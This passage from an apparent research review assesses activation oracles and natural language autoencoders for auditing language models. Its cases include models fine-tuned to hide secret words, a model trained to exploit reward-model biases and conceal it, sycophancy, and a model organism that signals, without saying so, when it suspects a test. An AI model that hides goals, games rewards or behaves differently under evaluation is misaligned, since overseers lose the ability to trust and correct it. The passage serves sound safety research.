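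For the secret words, the oracle read the activations of a prompt demanding the word, then answered the question "What is the secret word in this text?" It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which applies the model's output layer to activations from earlier layers. On the hidden instructions, the oracle was right 59% of the time and the best earlier method 52%. The strongest method that didn't use activations had the model continue a user's message beginning with words like "The secret is". The oracles matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third.

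Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each task and kept the one that did better on separate validation prompts, which should inflate the scores very little. Their choice of where to insert activations mattered more. They inserted them after the oracle's second layer instead of its first, partly because this improved performance by 11% on the hidden-instruction task itself, where the oracle beat the best earlier method by only 7 points. The hidden instructions are also a weaker test of what a decoder can get beyond the text, because the prompt contains them in encoded form. An oracle that recovered the characters could in principle decode them by itself.

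The secret words avoid this problem because they are not in the prompt, so rebuilding the prompt can't produce the right answer. The oracle's training also included no secret-keeping models, so it can't have learned which fine-tuned model goes with which word.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran this test on a larger scale, with 20 words, 100 prompts and three questions, making 6,000 trials for each of four oracles. Without activations, an oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. They also tried a forced choice, in which the answer was whichever of the 20 words the oracle assigned the highest probability.

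| Target model | Correct, free answer | Correct, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

These scores are all far above 5%, which is good evidence that the oracles extract information that only the fine-tuned model could supply. The free answers also understate how much the oracles extract. Nearly all the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic words such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of those cases, the oracles picked the right word in the forced choice.

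However, the scores depend heavily on which layer the activations come from. For Qwen3.6 27B, Torrielli and colleagues found 6% accuracy with activations from halfway through the model and 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through. Accuracy also varied about tenfold between secret words. And a forced choice needs a list of candidates, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal doesn't have.

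### The same words with a different state behind them

A secret word is a fixed property of a model, but many safety questions are about something that changes from one conversation to the next, such as whether the model is confused or giving in to the user. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) used such questions to test the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released for Qwen3 models.

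The test used 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a necessary fact. For example, one version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. The oracle received the activations of neutral fragments that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, such as "That means we only need to". If the oracle read more than the words, it should sometimes have answered differently for the two versions, but it gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

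This is strong evidence that the oracle relied on the words, but weaker evidence that it missed something the model represented, because the model may not have represented the gap at all. Bauer and colleagues describe the questions in their own version of the test as ones where the model lacks a fact and doesn't recognise this. A probe that could distinguish the two versions using the same activations would have helped to show whether the model represented the gap.

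In an arithmetic test, the model had to answer without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer before the model produced it. The oracle kept giving "10" and "12", whether the answer was 138 or −8369. Jakkli and colleagues did not check whether the right number was among the oracle's other likely answers. The model may also not have worked out every digit of a multi-digit answer before it started writing.

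To test for sycophancy, Jakkli and colleagues used moral questions on which Qwen3 32B reliably changed its answer when the prompt mentioned the user's preference, but its reasoning never mentioned the user. The oracle had to tell ten of these responses from ten given without this hint. Its AUROC was 0.60 with the whole response, and 0.55 when it had to predict the model's answer from the tokens just before that answer. A linear probe reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training data, so this doesn't show that the information was there.

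The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to backtrack, with about 10% of its answers correct and specific. After Jakkli and colleagues removed those that a language model could give from the preceding text, about 5% were left, or roughly 100 out of 2,300 cases. They then edited 15 pieces of reasoning to introduce a different mistake, without changing the words whose activations the oracle read. When the oracle correctly changed its explanation, it always repeated a keyword from just before those words. In one case, the model originally checked a multiplication with an algebraic identity and, after the edit, by its last digit. The oracle changed its explanation to match, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the words whose activations it read.

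Another problem was that the oracle could answer from its own knowledge. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, it seemed to reveal information that Qwen withheld, but on some topics it revealed at least as much without receiving any activations. Training it as an oracle had apparently weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. Jakkli and colleagues recommend a run without activations as a standard check, which can expose answers that come from the oracle itself.

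Oracles seemed to recover some information on tasks closer to their training. They predicted neighbouring words better than a language model that saw only the words at the same positions. When the researchers pushed the model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change even when a language model reading the text did not. Given four possible reasons for backtracking, the oracle chose the right one 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that saw only the words. But that test had only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

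### Was the scoring to blame?

Bauer and colleagues argue that the near-chance results on tasks like sycophancy largely reflect the Qwen oracles' bias towards "No", and they may be partly right. On their own sycophancy task, this bias left the original oracle's accuracy at 0.50 despite an AUROC of 0.83.

This explanation is only partial, because 0.60 and 0.55 are AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. The small sample is a better explanation for the difference between 0.60 and 0.83. With ten responses of each kind, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.60 runs from about 0.35 to 0.85, so the two results may not conflict. Bauer and colleagues also used a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, while the earlier sycophancy test used Qwen3 32B.

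Their larger contribution is AObench, a set of 11 tasks for comparing oracles. It includes versions of the missing-information and arithmetic tests, and a task that checks whether an oracle gives meaningfully different answers for activations taken from identical words in different contexts. Their improved oracle raised a combined score for avoiding hallucinations from 69% to 85%. Its score for specificity rose only from 0.08 to 0.21, where 0 is chance. They call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in ease of use substantial.

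As the best test of whether an oracle learns anything beyond the text, they also trained a model on the same objective but gave it all the preceding text instead of activations. It did about as well as the oracle, but they ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up, a monitor with access to the text would gain little from an oracle, since a copy of the target model can compute the same activations from that text. An oracle could still be useful for auditing a fine-tuned model that differs from the copy, as the secret words show. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks about reasoning, the oracles matched linear probes but never significantly beat them.

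### Which answers should an auditor believe?

An oracle that is right 40% of the time would be quite useful if we could tell which of its answers were right. Bauer and colleagues asked for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases passed the filter. Since the kept answers were correct in only about 18% of all cases, the filter discards roughly three fifths of the correct answers.

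Torrielli and colleagues compared several measures of confidence in more detail. They wanted to know whether a measure ranks correct answers above wrong ones, which AUROC shows, and whether it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

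ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. For example, when asked how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100, the Gemma 2 9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. It was right 21.7% of the time, so its calibration error was 1 − 0.217 = 0.783.

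The written number was not useful for the other oracles either. Its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.53, and the Qwen3.6 27B oracle wrote higher numbers, on average, when it was wrong. The same question worked better when Torrielli and colleagues offered five labels, from "very low" to "very high", and measured the probability the oracle assigned to "very high". This measure had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.81 and was the best calibrated for both 27B oracles. Agreement among 20 answers was somewhat better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.89 at an ordinary sampling temperature. The forced choice was best, at 0.92 to 0.96. An auditor who kept only the most probable half of the forced-choice answers would have at least nine in ten correct for every oracle.

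Agreement between answers is a good sign of correctness on this task because the wrong answers tend to vary. It would fail for an oracle that repeats one answer regardless of the activations, and the arithmetic oracle that kept answering "10" might have shown very high agreement. An auditor therefore also needs to know how often the same answer comes up when the activations are missing or come from a different model.

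### An oracle that learned not to name a word

Bersia and Gaintseva found that training an oracle on the activations of the model under investigation can make the oracle worse at revealing what the auditor wants to know. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book) while giving helpful hints. They then trained an oracle on the activations of each copy, with the same general training questions as before, and compared these oracles with one trained on the original Qwen3.

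| Source of the oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for models trained only on the guessing game. For models that also learned to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences were smaller. The blind spot depended on the oracle's training, not on the model it was reading. On a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

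A plausible reason is that all of the oracle's training activations contained a trace of the secret word, which almost never helped it answer the question. The oracle would then have learned to ignore the trace.

When the target model was giving hints, a probe on the oracle's own activations could still identify the word more than 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So an oracle's failure to report something doesn't show that the information is absent from the target model or from the oracle itself. However, the probe's training and test examples came from the same ten models, so it may have learned to identify the checkpoint instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this limit for their probes on the target models, which were at least 98% accurate even when the models were answering unrelated questions, such as sums.

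The oracle trained on the original Qwen3 provides better evidence, because it could name the word from the same activations without having been trained on a secret-keeping model. Bersia and Gaintseva also switched off the fine-tuned oracle's learned changes in one group of layers at a time. Doing this in layers 18 to 23 restored the probability of the hidden word the most, so enough information about the word had reached those layers.

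### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

To train an oracle, researchers need questions about activations with known answers, which are scarce. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present Anthropic's way around this. One copy of the target model turns an activation h into a description in words, and another copy turns the description back into an activation ĥ. Reinforcement learning trains the first copy, and ordinary regression trains the second, to reduce the average reconstruction error:

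L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

They report the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

This is R² applied to whole activations. Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which brings R² to about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

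This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in theory develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. The describing copy could also repeat the prompt. The descriptions sometimes quote it, but at under 500 tokens they are too short to copy in full the longer texts that the training activations came from.

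The descriptions contain many false details, and training did not make these less frequent. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These findings all concern claims about the text, which readers can check against the text itself. Claims about the model's plans or suspicions might be either more or less reliable.

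Better training can reduce invented details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* rewards a decoder for rebuilt texts that preserve names and numbers and allow another model to answer questions about the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average score on such questions was 0.61, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier decoder. However, 28% of the rebuilt texts became highly repetitive. The method makes a decoder more faithful to the input text, so it is not obviously useful for recovering information that the text doesn't contain.

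To test whether the model uses the information in the descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though some of the resulting lines were odd.

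The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd number, and the model almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than a random change to the activation. The edit did not name any number, so this is better evidence that the description captured something that influenced the model's choice.

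Independent evidence can also confirm a decoder's description. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led Anthropic to suspect its training data, and it found prompts there that had been translated into English while the replies were left in the original language.

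The quantitative evaluations are less informative because their scores can't show that the descriptions reveal more than the text does. The descriptions got better at revealing things like a user's occupation during training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model given the full text would probably score high on all of these tasks. They use the tasks to compare autoencoders with each other.

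An auditing test addresses this question more directly. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data, and some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the invented study. But both model copies in the autoencoder started from the audited model, so they had been trained on the same documents. The copy that writes the descriptions might therefore have mentioned the study because of that training, not because of the activations. However, an autoencoder trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models, although it presumably had the same knowledge from training, so the choice of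 activations clearly mattered.

### Words that come up for every model

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied autoencoders to the secret-word game. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the secret-keeping model on the same neutral prompt and had the autoencoder describe the difference. They counted an activation as a success if any of four descriptions contained the secret word. They recovered the word for most of the models by that measure.

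Four attempts make lucky hits more likely. If each description had a 20% chance of containing "book" regardless of the model, at least one of four would contain it 59% of the time. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore counted how often each model's descriptions named the other models' words. Most words appeared considerably more often for the right model, but "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared often for all of them, which explains the high success rates for those two words. Studies reporting that a decoder found a hidden word should include this control.

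They also trained the autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B further, with a reward for naming the secret word. On models hiding words it had not trained on, the share of descriptions with the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of wrong words mostly stayed below 2%. The extra training helped much less for Gemma 3 12B, where the share rose from 5.9% to 10.0%. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles also trained on secret-keeping models but got worse. The results probably differ because their training never rewarded an oracle for reporting the secret.

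A decoder may not be the best tool for finding what fine-tuning changed. The same researchers tested three Qwen models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports. An AI agent used each method's output to guess the subject of the training, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5. The autoencoder averaged 2.67 and an activation oracle 3.18. An older method that needs no trained decoder did best, at 3.55. An agent that could only talk to the models scored 1.80.

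### Does the model suspect a test?

Decoders could be particularly valuable for detecting when a model recognises a safety test without saying so. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the decoder's descriptions can't be checked against a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made changes that should raise or lower a model's suspicion that it was being tested, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each response from Claude Opus 4.6 and counted the response as "aware" if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the descriptions.

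| Change | Expected effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests instead of ordinary use | More awareness | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, against 4% on coding sessions by Anthropic staff |
| Adding or subtracting a direction for "this is a test" | More or less awareness | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to look realistic | Less awareness | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences small enough to be chance |

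On 7 of the 10 tests in the top row, the model never mentioned being tested. The results are all in the same direction, so the descriptions are probably related to something like suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the measure is not calibrated, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time. On a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less awareness of being tested than the model's own words did.

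The comparison with ordinary use is also imprecise. The 4% comes from 2 of 50 coding sessions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. A test with a rate just above 5% may therefore not differ from ordinary use.

A more serious difficulty is that two of the three changes alter the text. Some descriptions counted as showing awareness because they linked the prompt to a well-known benchmark, for example by calling it a "GPQA-style question". The describing copy of Claude can recognise such a question too, so this may show only that the activation identifies the kind of text. That can easily mislead, as when Devbunova's probe labelled ordinary requests as tests when they had a benchmark's format. Adding a direction to the activations leaves the prompt unchanged, but the autoencoder reads the altered activations and could report the added direction even if the model did not use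 it. Subtracting the direction is more informative, because the test is then whether reported awareness falls below its natural level.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) created the missing label for each prompt by training Qwen3.5 27B to write a section sign (§) whenever it believes it is being tested. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that behave this way. Further training stopped the model from discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning.

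The sign seems to be a reasonable label. On harmful requests from HarmBench, the model wrote it 5% of the time, but 94% when the prompt said this was a test. When the prompt said it was not a test, the rate fell below 1% on every reported dataset. However, the model reacted mostly to the format of exam questions rather than to requests with a suspicious purpose. It also rarely wrote the sign in tasks with tools, even when told about the test.

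Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether activations from before the sign could predict it. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 over four datasets, and a method that translates activations into likely words reached 0.72. The activation oracle reached 0.63, with scores from 0.52 to 0.72. These results are the best of many variants, so they are probably somewhat inflated. On one dataset, the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.97, higher than any of the three methods scored at the position where they generally worked best.

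The oracle's training added very little. Without it, the same model had a median AUROC of 0.36 on the same question, so it tended to get the answer backwards. Reversing its answers raises the median to 0.64, slightly above the trained oracle's, although an auditor without labels would not know to reverse them. Donnelly and colleagues did not test a natural language autoencoder. Their model would test one more strictly than the three changes above, because it labels each prompt separately and a reader of the text could take the same test for comparison.
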